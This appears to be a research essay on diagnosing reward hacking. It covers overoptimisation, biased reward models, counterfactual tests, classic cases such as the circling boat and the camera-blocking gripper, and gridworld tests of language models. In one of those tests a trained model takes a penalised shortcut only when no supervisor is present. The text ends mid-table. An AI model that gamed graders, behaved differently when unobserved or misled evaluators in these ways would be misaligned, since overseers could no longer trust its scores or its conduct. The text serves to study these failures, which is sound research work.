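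An investigator who finds a downturn in the true value can check whether reducing optimisation pressure restores it. With a trained policy, this means going back to earlier checkpoints. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. Each proxy grader was based on the same model as the policy, and a stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert. The expert's score rose at first and then fell within a few hundred steps. The turning point could vary a lot between runs, so a number of steps that is safe in one run may be too many in another.

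Ye and Benton found that even the best early checkpoints achieved only 8% of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores for stories, and 39% for research plans. Continuing from an overoptimised checkpoint with a better grading prompt gained little, but regularly retraining the grader on fresh expert feedback recovered most or all of the improvement. This would be expected if the policy had moved beyond the range where the grader was reliable, but it isn't conclusive, because fresh feedback can also teach a grader to ignore a feature that never deserved reward.

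Investigators also have to rule out faults in the training set-up. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the share of held-out questions answered correctly fell from about 27% to 20% while the training score rose. The collapse happened again after the team doubled the limit on answer length. They concluded that the structure of the reward was the root cause, but the experiment ruled out only the length limit.

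Best-of-n selection gives a cleaner test because it never changes the model's weights. If the true value falls as n grows, the model can't have learned the behaviour during the optimisation, and selection by a flawed reward is enough to explain the fall. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a reward model to choose among Llama 3.2 3B's answers to school maths problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that larger n also favoured overrated candidates in models that control robots. Choosing candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, worked only modestly better than always taking the top one.

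Other tests check whether the outputs have become unlike the reward model's training data. One is to score the outputs with several reward models trained separately. Their scores should differ more on answers unlike those they were trained on, so growing disagreement suggests that the policy has left the range where the reward is valid.

The weakness of this test is that reward models can share their mistakes. Afrin and Shihab split each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and a part u that is its own. For J judges with equally variable errors,

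variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

The shared error, c, doesn't appear in the second line. Four judges with Var(c) = 4 and Var(u) = 1 have an expected disagreement of 0.75, and their average has an error variance of 4.25. Four others with Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 4 have an expected disagreement of 3, but their average has an error variance of only 1. The second panel is therefore more accurate even though its judges disagree more. Afrin and Shihab prove that nothing calculated from the judges' scores alone can reveal the shared error. In their audit of real models, a panel of four was equivalent to only about one and a half independent judges.

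*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained on the average verdict of four evaluators from different developers. The average kept rising after the model's true accuracy on maths problems had begun to fall. Agreement among evaluators is therefore weak evidence that the reward still works, although high disagreement is a reasonable sign of unfamiliar outputs.

The most direct test measures how far the outputs lie from the data the reward model was trained on. Investigators often lack that data and use ordinary outputs of the starting model instead. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, keeping mainly what helps to predict human preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked answers lay far from the starting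 model's answers in this compressed form. The researchers flag an answer if fewer than 1% of ordinary answers would lie as far out, and they use the share of flagged answers to measure how severe the hacking is. The evidence depends on GPT-4's judgement of which answers were hacks.

Yu and colleagues also changed how answers were selected. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so they subtracted its error from the reward. Accuracy on the maths problems at n = 512 rose from 71.5% to 81.1%. Picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward gave 80.3%. The improvement may therefore mean that unusual answers had caused the decline, or only that typical answers are right more often on these problems.

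### Why a downturn doesn't identify the cause

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as optimisation increases: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. A fall from the start counts against extremal failure, because the proxy reward was then misleading even close to the starting model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) may report such a case. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, a legal reasoning model's proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its correct answers on 84 held-out questions fell from 42 to 28. The KL divergence was still below 0.01.

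A gold score that rises and then falls is harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in their experiments mainly to extremal failure. They expected causal failure to look like noise, which opens a gap between the proxy and gold scores without making the gold score fall. If so, a gap without a fall could come from causal failure or noise. A fall doesn't reliably rule out causal failure either, because improving the proxy may use up resources that the true objective needs.

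*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why the true reward can start to fall while the proxy keeps rising. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and training moves through it roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If this direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest, both rewards increase at first. When training reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

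A simplified example has the same geometry. An agent has up to three hours to prepare a report and spends x hours on formatting and y hours on checking facts. The true value is y, and the proxy is 2x + y. The proxy rises fastest when the agent adds two hours of formatting for every hour of checking, so the agent does this until it reaches x = 2 and y = 1, where the proxy is 5 and the true value is 1. All three hours are now in use, so the agent can raise the proxy further only by moving time from checking to formatting. It ends at x = 3 and y = 0, where the proxy is 6 and the true value is 0.

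This gives the familiar rise and fall in true value, but the failure is causal because the proxy rewarded formatting throughout, and formatting never had any value. Returning to an earlier checkpoint would raise the true value, just as it would under extremal failure.

In this example, the proxy curve does give a warning, because its slope falls from about 2.2 per unit of distance before the turn to 0.7 after it. Karwowski and colleagues use such slowdowns in a stopping rule, which needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. In their simulations, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it lost 10% to 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also doesn't identify the cause. To find out whether formatting was ever worth rewarding, an investigator has to change the formatting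 while keeping the facts the same.

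## How can one tell that the reward tracked something that does not produce the goal?

Noticing that good answers share a feature is different from finding out what happens when somebody changes it. Statisticians write these as two different averages:

- observing the feature: E[U | X = x]
- setting the feature: E[U | do(X = x)]

Here U is an answer's true value and X is the feature, for example its length. The first average covers only the answers that happen to have length x, while the second covers all the answers after someone sets their length to x.

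Suppose half the people who write answers know the subject. Their answers are worth 8 and everyone else's are worth 2, regardless of length. Informed writers have more to say, so 80% of their answers are long, compared with 20% of the others'. They therefore produce 80% of the long answers and 20% of the short ones:

- E[U | X = long] = 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8
- E[U | X = short] = 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2

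Long answers are better by 3.6 points on average. But if an editor pads every short answer, half of the answers still come from informed writers, so E[U | do(X = long)] = 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. Trimming every long answer without losing information also gives an average of 5, so length has no effect on value.

A reward model that detects only length would learn to score long answers 6.8 and short ones 3.2. These scores would be right on average for the answers it learned from and for any new batch from the same writers. A policy trained on this reward can pad every answer, raising the average score from 5 to 6.8 without changing the answers' average value of 5.

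To diagnose a causal failure, the investigator has to measure how setting the feature changes both the reward model's score and the answer's true value. In this example, padding a short answer raises the score by 3.6 but doesn't change the true value. The rise in score alone would be little evidence of a failure, because a good reward model should respond to features that improve an answer.

### Building pairs that differ in one feature

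The investigator first needs a feature to test. Reading high-scoring outputs may suggest one, and language models can help with the search. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose and refine candidate biases, and found that a leading reward model often favoured redundant spacing and made-up content. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into readable rubrics, whose criteria could also be tested.

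A plausible explanation of what earned a reward is often wrong. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4o what had earned one of two answers to the same prompt the higher score. The researchers then added the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Both scores moved in the predicted direction for only 35% to 38% of the proposals, depending on the reward model. Explainer models trained on the results of such tests reached 38% to 48%. A language model made the edits, so some of the failures may be due to clumsy rewriting rather than a wrong explanation.

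Rewriting a response can also make a feature seem to affect the reward when it doesn't, if the rewrite changes something else too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* by testing whether film reviews scored differently if they began with a vowel, which should not matter. They added typing errors only to the reviews that began with a vowel. GPT-4o then rewrote each review and was meant to change only the opening, but it also corrected the spelling. One misspelt review scored −7.6 and its rewrite scored −5.6, so the opening vowel seemed to lower the score by two points.

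The paper's solution is to rewrite the text a second time and compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite of the same review restored the opening vowel but not the typing errors, and it also scored −5.6. The estimated effect of the vowel was therefore zero, which is correct. The method works if the rewriter makes the same stray changes in both directions, and if those changes affect the score equally whether or not the feature is present.

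When Reber and colleagues applied this correction to leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of long and short answers had suggested. They concluded that much of the reported length bias might come from how researchers had measured it.

Double rewriting doesn't remove changes that go in only one direction, and rewriting for length is especially likely to introduce them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the method to test five suspect features. In its sample pair for length, the short answer lists the benefits of exercise, and the long one also specifies jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day. If a reward model scores the long answer higher, it may be responding to the extra detail rather than the length. For some features, the investigator can avoid this problem by inserting a fixed phrase instead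 of asking a language model to rewrite the text.

### What audits of reward models have found

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models and three language models used as judges. For each feature, they built 100 pairs of answers and measured quality by the majority choice of three people. Overall, the models' choices differed from the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. On the pairs testing vagueness and unnecessary jargon, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time.

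The human choices help interpret some of the other results. The models preferred answers formatted as lists in 89.5% of pairs. This is a weaker bias than the figure suggests, because people usually preferred the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs. The language-model judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while the reward models and people both chose it about 50% of the time. An investigator who suspects a flattery bias therefore has to test the particular grader used in training.

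In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have turned this slight tendency into a much stronger one. Retraining them on pairs in which the worse answer had the jargon reduced their disagreement with people by 17.1 percentage points, which supports this explanation.

Human preference is an imperfect measure of true value because people may like an answer that flatters them or sounds confident. Questions with known answers avoid this problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used such questions to audit five reward models, four recent and one older.

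One test for length bias used school maths problems and measured how often each reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. The correct answers were either concise, averaging 171 words, or padded, averaging 477. The older model chose the correct answer far more often when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. An investigator therefore can't assume that a reward model favours length just because earlier ones did.

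To test for a bias towards confidence, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without this phrase. Adding it to a correct answer made the models choose that answer over a wrong one 22.6% less often on average.

The test for agreement with the user changed the question instead of the answers. The researchers kept only questions that a reward model had judged correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Agreement often accompanies correctness because users are often right, but a user's suggestion doesn't change the solution to a maths problem. When the researchers tried to subtract this bias from the models' internal representations, they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing some agreement with right ones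 or causing other problems.

### Checking whether the policy followed the feature

A biased reward model explains an incident only if training moved the policy towards the feature. The investigator can measure the feature in outputs from before and after training, then estimate how much of the rise in reward came from it.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of the rise in reward came from longer answers, using the reward models of that time. They sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. On one question-answering dataset, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the reward rose by 0.82. Higher scores at a given length accounted for only 2% of the gain there, compared with 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions.

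These figures are observational, so the longer answers could also have been more informative. The researchers therefore replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On the question-answering data, language-model judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. On dialogue, the figures were 64% with the length-only reward and 63% with ordinary training.

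The judges' preference for long answers doesn't fully explain the result. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and picked the longest, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time on the question-answering data, although it was longer on average than the answers from length-only training. Training on length must have also changed the answers in some other way that the judges liked. The experiment shows that the learned reward achieved little more than a length formula, but it doesn't show that everything the policy learned from it was worthless.

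When researchers plant a bias in the reward themselves, they can be certain of the cause. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with a grader that scored answers against a rubric. Another grader added 0.5 to the score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. On a test of instruction following, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without the bonus, and 23.7 after training with the bonus for self-praise. Early in training, before the hacking began, self-praise was less common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, so the model didn't need a positive correlation between self-praise and success to learn it.

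In two of the eight runs, the policy never learned to exploit the planted bonus. The paper suggests that the rewarded behaviour was too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover it in the time available. A real reward model can likewise have a bias that played no part in the incident under investigation.

If the feature caused the failure, training on a reward that no longer favours it should produce a better policy. However, the repaired reward may have other flaws, which can make the result misleading.

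In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with penalties of different sizes for long answers. With the largest penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens, compared with 204 without a penalty. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without a penalty left both unchanged, so the penalty caused these shifts.

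The researchers think that once the policy could no longer gain reward through length, it gained it by sounding confident instead. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty also discourages it. Another possibility is that the longer answers had been more accurate partly because they were longer. Either way, shorter answers are not enough to show that the repair worked.

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score on a fixed set of answers can settle the matter in general, even if the investigator knows the true value of every answer. They constructed cases with the same reward model, repair and scores, but different starting policies. Training produced a real improvement in one case and a less valuable policy in another. The investigator therefore has to examine what the policy produces after retraining, and measure other suspect features as well as quality. None of the 30 published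 repair methods the researchers surveyed came with all of this evidence.

### Wrong reward, wrong goal or altered measurement

Two other failures can look like a reward for the wrong feature. Suppose a cleaning robot leaves a floor dirty. Its reward may have tracked the wrong feature, such as how long the vacuum motor ran, so the robot learned to run the motor while standing still. Or the reward may have measured dust correctly, but the dust in the training rooms always lay along the walls, so the robot learned to follow walls and now misses the dust in the middle of a new room. Or the reward may be based on a camera image of the floor, and the robot has covered the lens with a picture of a clean floor.

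The investigator can tell these apart by giving the original grader accurate information about the run and comparing its new score with the one the run received.

| What went wrong | Recorded score | Score with accurate information |
|---|---|---|
| The reward measured the wrong feature | High | High |
| The reward was right, but the policy learned the wrong goal | Low | Low |
| The policy altered the measurement | High | Low |

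The investigator can first rule out luck by repeating the scoring under the original conditions. The grader must be exactly as it was during training, because a repaired one would give the motor-running robot a low score too.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used a comparison of this kind to show that a learned reward was wrong. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on about 52,000 comparisons between pairs of runs, then trained one robot on each learned reward and another on the true reward. The table gives the results.

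| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Learned reward's score for each robot (learned / true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 / 3.4 |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 / 124.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 / 10.3 |

The learned rewards gave higher scores to the robots that failed more often. The fault was therefore in the rewards, not in the training algorithm, which had optimized them successfully. The rewards' high accuracy on new pairs had not revealed the problem, because those pairs came from the same kinds of runs as the training data.

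These rewards failed for different reasons. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The reward model's input included joint angles and speeds, which did not affect the true reward. Removing such inputs greatly improved the robot's performance, which fits causal failure. In the feeding task, the reward rose as the spoon moved from front to back, even after it had passed the patient's mouth. Nearly all the training runs approached from the front, where moving the spoon back brought it closer to the mouth. Deliberately moving the spoon back within that range would have shown a real benefit, so this case looks more like extremal failure.

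Researchers call the wall-following robot's problem goal misgeneralisation. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of a game-playing agent that learned to run right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always on that side. During training, the right and wrong goals earn the same reward, so the scores don't reveal the problem. A low score in a new setting could also mean that the agent is incompetent. To check, the investigator can move the dust and see whether the robot still follows the walls skilfully. Strictly speaking, this isn't reward hacking, because the failing run scores badly on the proxy too. It can look like reward hacking if nobody scores the agent's runs after deployment.

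To detect an altered measurement, the investigator needs a second measurement that the policy couldn't affect, such as one from another camera. If a simulated robot held its hand between the first camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object, its score would be lower when measured from the second camera. The lower score would show only that the original measurement was false. A lens that had become dirty by accident could produce the same result, so the investigator also has to trace the false measurement to something the robot did.

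## What caused the well-known cases in reinforcement learning?

The most famous examples of reward hacking come from agents that played video games or controlled simulated robots. Krakovna's collection, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, held about 60 cases by 2020. The original accounts of the best-known ones are short, sometimes a single sentence and a video. They usually establish what was wrong with the reward but contain few of the tests that would show which kind of failure occurred.

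### The boat that circled for points

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. Players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points directly for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

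The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

The only evidence is a video and this comparison of scores, but it rules out some explanations. The 20% is an average, so one lucky run can't account for it. The game also counted the targets correctly, so the measurement wasn't false. OpenAI says that circling earned more than a boat could get by completing the course normally, so the reward favoured the loop and the agent hadn't just settled for a poor strategy.

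The best-supported cause is a causal failure. A boat that races around the course passes targets on the way, so a high score normally accompanies progress, but hitting a target doesn't bring the finish any closer. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, blame poorly designed reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal. (The points were in fact the game's own scoring system, not an extra that OpenAI had added.) They note that shaping can change which strategy is best unless it is potential-based. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, a potential-based bonus for moving from situation s to situation s′ is

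F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ measures progress. Suppose Φ rises by 10 for each tenth of the course completed. A boat that advances a tenth and then drifts back gains 10 and loses 10, so a full circle earns nothing. In CoastRunners, every circle earned three more targets.

The label is open to dispute. Under Krakovna's own mapping of Goodhart failures to design steps, the boat is an extremal case, and higher scores may well have gone with finishing among people who were trying to race. The missing test is to remove half the targets from the course and have a boat follow the same route. If it finishes in the same time, hitting targets never helped, and the failure is causal. Retraining the agent with targets that don't reappear would then confirm that the reappearing targets caused the circling.

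### The arm that flipped a brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Random movements almost never produce a stack, so the team also rewarded parts of the task. In the published version, the reward at each time step is 0.125 when the fingers are near the brick, 0.25 when the arm has grasped it, and 1 when the bricks are stacked. The program counts the brick as grasped if it is at least 3 cm above the table, on the assumption that the arm must then be holding it.

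While the team was designing these rewards, one agent flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. According to the paper, this happened because the program had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues say the point was on the underside, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down. They describe its height as the reward for the whole stacking task, whereas Popov and colleagues describe it as part of the grasping reward.

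This is also a causal failure, and the evidence for it is better than in the boat's case because the grader was a short formula that the researchers could inspect. Lifting a brick raises its underside, but so does flipping it. To confirm the diagnosis, the team could have rescored the recorded flips using the brick's centre, then retrained the agent with only that change. The finished policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials, but the team had also encountered several other faults in the rewards, so this success doesn't isolate the effect of the reference point.

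One of those other faults had a different cause. An agent held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Under the published values, an agent with 100 steps left earns 25 by holding the brick. If it instead lets go, earns nothing for ten steps and then has a finished stack for the other 90, it earns 90. The reward ranked the two strategies correctly, but the agent would have had to go through a period of lower reward to discover the better one. *Specification gaming examples in AI* excludes solutions that are merely suboptimal, so this isn't a hack by its definition.

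### The gripper that seemed to hold a ball

The gripper's reward came from people. In the method of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a person watches two clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on its predictions. If R_A and R_B are the total predicted rewards for clips A and B, the basic formula is

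P(person prefers A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

Suppose people prefer a successful grasp to an obvious miss nine times out of ten. The reward model then learns to score the grasp higher by log 9, or about 2.2. If a hand hovering in front of the object looks the same as a grasp, people will prefer it to a miss just as often, so the reward model will also learn to score it about 2.2 higher than a miss.

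Krakovna and colleagues cite this paper as their source for the gripper case, but the paper doesn't describe it. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), covers the case in two sentences and an animation. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it looked as if it were holding it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. They report that this fixed the problem, but give no success rates from before or after.

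The best-supported cause is that people judged grasps from a single camera angle and rewarded what looked like a grasp. The repair supports this, because the added lines would help a person who couldn't judge depth. Krakovna and colleagues mention that a learned reward can also go wrong when the reward model generalises badly to behaviour it hasn't seen. The repair doesn't rule that out, since people also supplied new judgements after the lines were added, and these could have corrected the reward model.

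The gripper's label is the most disputed. It could be a causal failure, in which the reward tracked how a grasp looks, or an altered measurement, in which the robot blocked the camera's view. The usual test is to give the original grader accurate information and see whether the score falls, but here the result depends on who counts as the grader. A person who saw the clip from the side would probably give it a lower score, which suggests an altered measurement, but the reward model might not. In the paper's other robot tasks, the reward model's input was the simulator's readings rather than video. If that was also true of the gripper, the model already had accurate information and still gave a high score, which would mean it had learned to reward the wrong thing.

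A third label is deception. OpenAI writes of policies that "trick the evaluators", and Krakovna and colleagues say that the agent learned to fool the human. Trial and error is enough to produce the behaviour, because any hand position that people mistook for a grasp would have earned reward. The missing test is to show people the same clips from a second angle and see whether they change their choices. Researchers could also move the camera and continue training. If the hand shifted into the new line of sight, that would show that its position depends on what people can see, but trial and error could produce this shift too.

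Christiano and colleagues document another failure with a proper comparison. They trained some reward models only on judgements from the start of training and others on judgements collected throughout, using the game's real score in place of a person's preferences. In the table-tennis game Pong, training with only the early judgements sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but won none, so the rallies went on forever. The researchers conclude that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward because the agent's behaviour changed after the judgements stopped. This is good evidence of an extremal failure, since the two setups differed only in when the judgements were made.

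### The walker that slid

Some agents exploit errors in the simulator rather than in the reward formula. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot from *AI Learns to Walk*, a 2019 video by the programmer Code Bullet. The robot was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground on its side. Krakovna and colleagues don't state the reward, though one based on distance travelled would explain the behaviour.

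The recorded evidence is the video. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the slide to a bug in the simulator, and more generally to a "failure of abstraction", in which designers make a wrong assumption about the agent's environment. If they are right, this is best classed as an extremal failure. The simulator was realistic enough for ordinary steps, and distance was a fair measure of walking, until training produced a posture that the simulator handled badly.

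The missing test is to replay the robot's movements in a different physics simulator. If the slide no longer works, it depended on the bug. If it still works, sliding is another way to cover distance, and the reward failed because it didn't require walking. The researchers should also replay an ordinary walk as a control, because small differences between simulators can make any robot fall.

### CoinRun, where the reward was right

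In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave their agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. This reward matched the goal they intended, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

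When the coin was in a random place, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. Like the wall-following robot, it had learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

The number of coins collected can conceal the problem by suggesting partial success. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent picks up the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

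Langosco and colleagues also tested the cause by changing the training levels while keeping the reward the same. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. These results are strong evidence that the training levels caused the failure.

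Moving the coin showed that the agent wasn't pursuing it. The agent might instead have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, or just moving right. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, so "move right" is the better description.

Their agent's network had two outputs. One chose the next move, and the other, called the critic, estimated future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, even as the agent ran past it. Across 950 images, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. An investigator who inspected only the critic would have concluded that the agent was aiming for the wall.

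Langosco's team also tested an agent from *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), and it too ignored coins that had been moved. Hilton's team had trained this agent on the ordinary game and calculated how much each object on the screen raised or lowered its estimate of future reward. Parts of the network responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws, and coins raised the estimate. Once, the network apparently misidentified a yellow-brown shape beside a wall as a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%. In ordinary levels the coin is always at the end, so a response to the coin there doesn't show that the agent would go after it anywhere else.

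Hilton and colleagues had better evidence about the buzzsaws because they edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to them. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. When they made the buzzsaws invisible on screen instead, the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to them. The part they had edited was therefore important, but the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. They didn't try the same edit on coins, which would have tested whether the agent was only moving right. If it was, it should still finish ordinary levels without being able to see the coin.

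### Why there is little evidence of intent

There is little reason to think these agents exploited their rewards deliberately, because they had few ways of learning what the intended task was. The robot arm received joint angles, speeds and the positions of the bricks. The boat learned from a score that didn't include finishing the race. Neither had a description of what its designers wanted or wrote down any reasoning that an investigator could read. The reward alone explains what the agents did. Networks of this kind might represent their designers' wishes in some form, but these cases provide no evidence that they do.

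The AI Incident Database labels the intent in the CoastRunners case "Unintentional", which can mislead readers because that category records whether the outcome was expected, not what the agent knew.

We can still reasonably say that such an agent has a goal. Langosco and colleagues define this by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, one that it is seeking some reward and the other that it is following an arbitrary rule for choosing moves. In a small grid world, they examined a path to the square where the goal had been during training. The negative log probability of the path was 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second, so the path was about 8 million (e^15.9) times more probable if the agent was seeking some reward. In this sense, an agent has a goal if assuming one predicts its behaviour well, even if the agent has no idea what its designers wanted.

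### The old tests with language models

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want, and they can write out their reasoning, so the question of intent is more open for them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested them on a text version of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017. In five of the nine games, the observed reward differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. The model sees a grid of characters and chooses a direction to move. Its instructions identify its own symbol and the four possible moves, but not the goal, the rewards or the meaning of the other symbols.

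One game, Boat Race, resembles CoastRunners. The agent earns reward by entering arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden score measures progress around the track. The table gives average results for episodes of up to 50 moves.

| Model | Condition | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | No goal stated | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | No goal stated | 9.43 | 12.66 |
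| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | No goal stated | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Told to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before training on the game | −24.20 | −23.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | After training on the game | about 22 | about 0 |

GPT-5-mini often stepped onto an arrow tile and back again, and continued even after noting in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking, but the label seems too strong because the model didn't know what earned reward, its observed reward was low, and confusion about the task explains the behaviour at least as well.

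Unclear instructions seem to have mattered a good deal. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score by 31 points and closed more than half of the gap between it and the Thinking model. The paper argues that unclear instructions aren't the main cause, because the Instruct model still did worse than the Thinking model after being told this.

The trained model is a much clearer case, because reinforcement learning on the observed reward taught Qwen2.5-7B to step back and forth on a single arrow tile. The gap between the observed reward and the hidden score grew from almost nothing to about 22 points. The hidden score also improved, from −23 to about 0, but the observed reward rose much more. A model with 14 billion parameters learned the same loop and reached similar scores, although the researchers had to stop that run before it had fully converged.

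Çağatan and Zhao attribute the loop to a failure of exploration, in which the model finds the loop at once and never tries a full lap. The reward also seems to have been at fault. In their results, the Thinking model completed laps and earned 24.07, only about two points more than the loop earned, so even a model that discovered laps would have gained little from them.

In another game, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score counts the violation either way. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Instructions to explore delayed use of the shortcut but didn't prevent it, and neither a longer record of past moves nor finer credit for individual moves helped. This is what one would expect if the reward caused the problem, because the shortcut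 earns more reward than the safe path when no supervisor is present. Training would therefore favour the shortcut even if the model had tried both.

The written reasoning was most useful in a game that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the best hidden score of the four large models, 41.27, because it didn't avoid the tile that could switch it off. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile, marked "I", for an item to collect. When the game switched it off, it wrote that the item "must have been picked up".

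## Can a transcript show that a model exploited its grader deliberately?

A transcript can reveal a misunderstanding, as it did when Qwen3 took the off switch for an item to collect. It is harder to show from a transcript that a model understood its task and cheated anyway. A model exploits its grader deliberately if it

- represents the intended task, meaning that it has information about what its designers want and this information can affect what it does,
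- recognises that its action violates that task, and
- takes the action because of the score.

The agent in the working-days example could fail any of these conditions and still write the same lookup table. It may have thought the five listed answers were the whole specification. It may have known that the programmer wanted a general function, written the table as a placeholder, and forgotten to replace it. Or it may have known that the table didn't fix the function and written it to avoid more work rather than to raise its score.

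| Condition | Supporting evidence in the transcript | Another explanation of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Represents the intended task | The agent writes that the function must work for any two dates | It repeats the instruction but doesn't use it |
| Recognises the violation | It writes that a lookup table isn't a real fix | It means to replace the table later and forgets |
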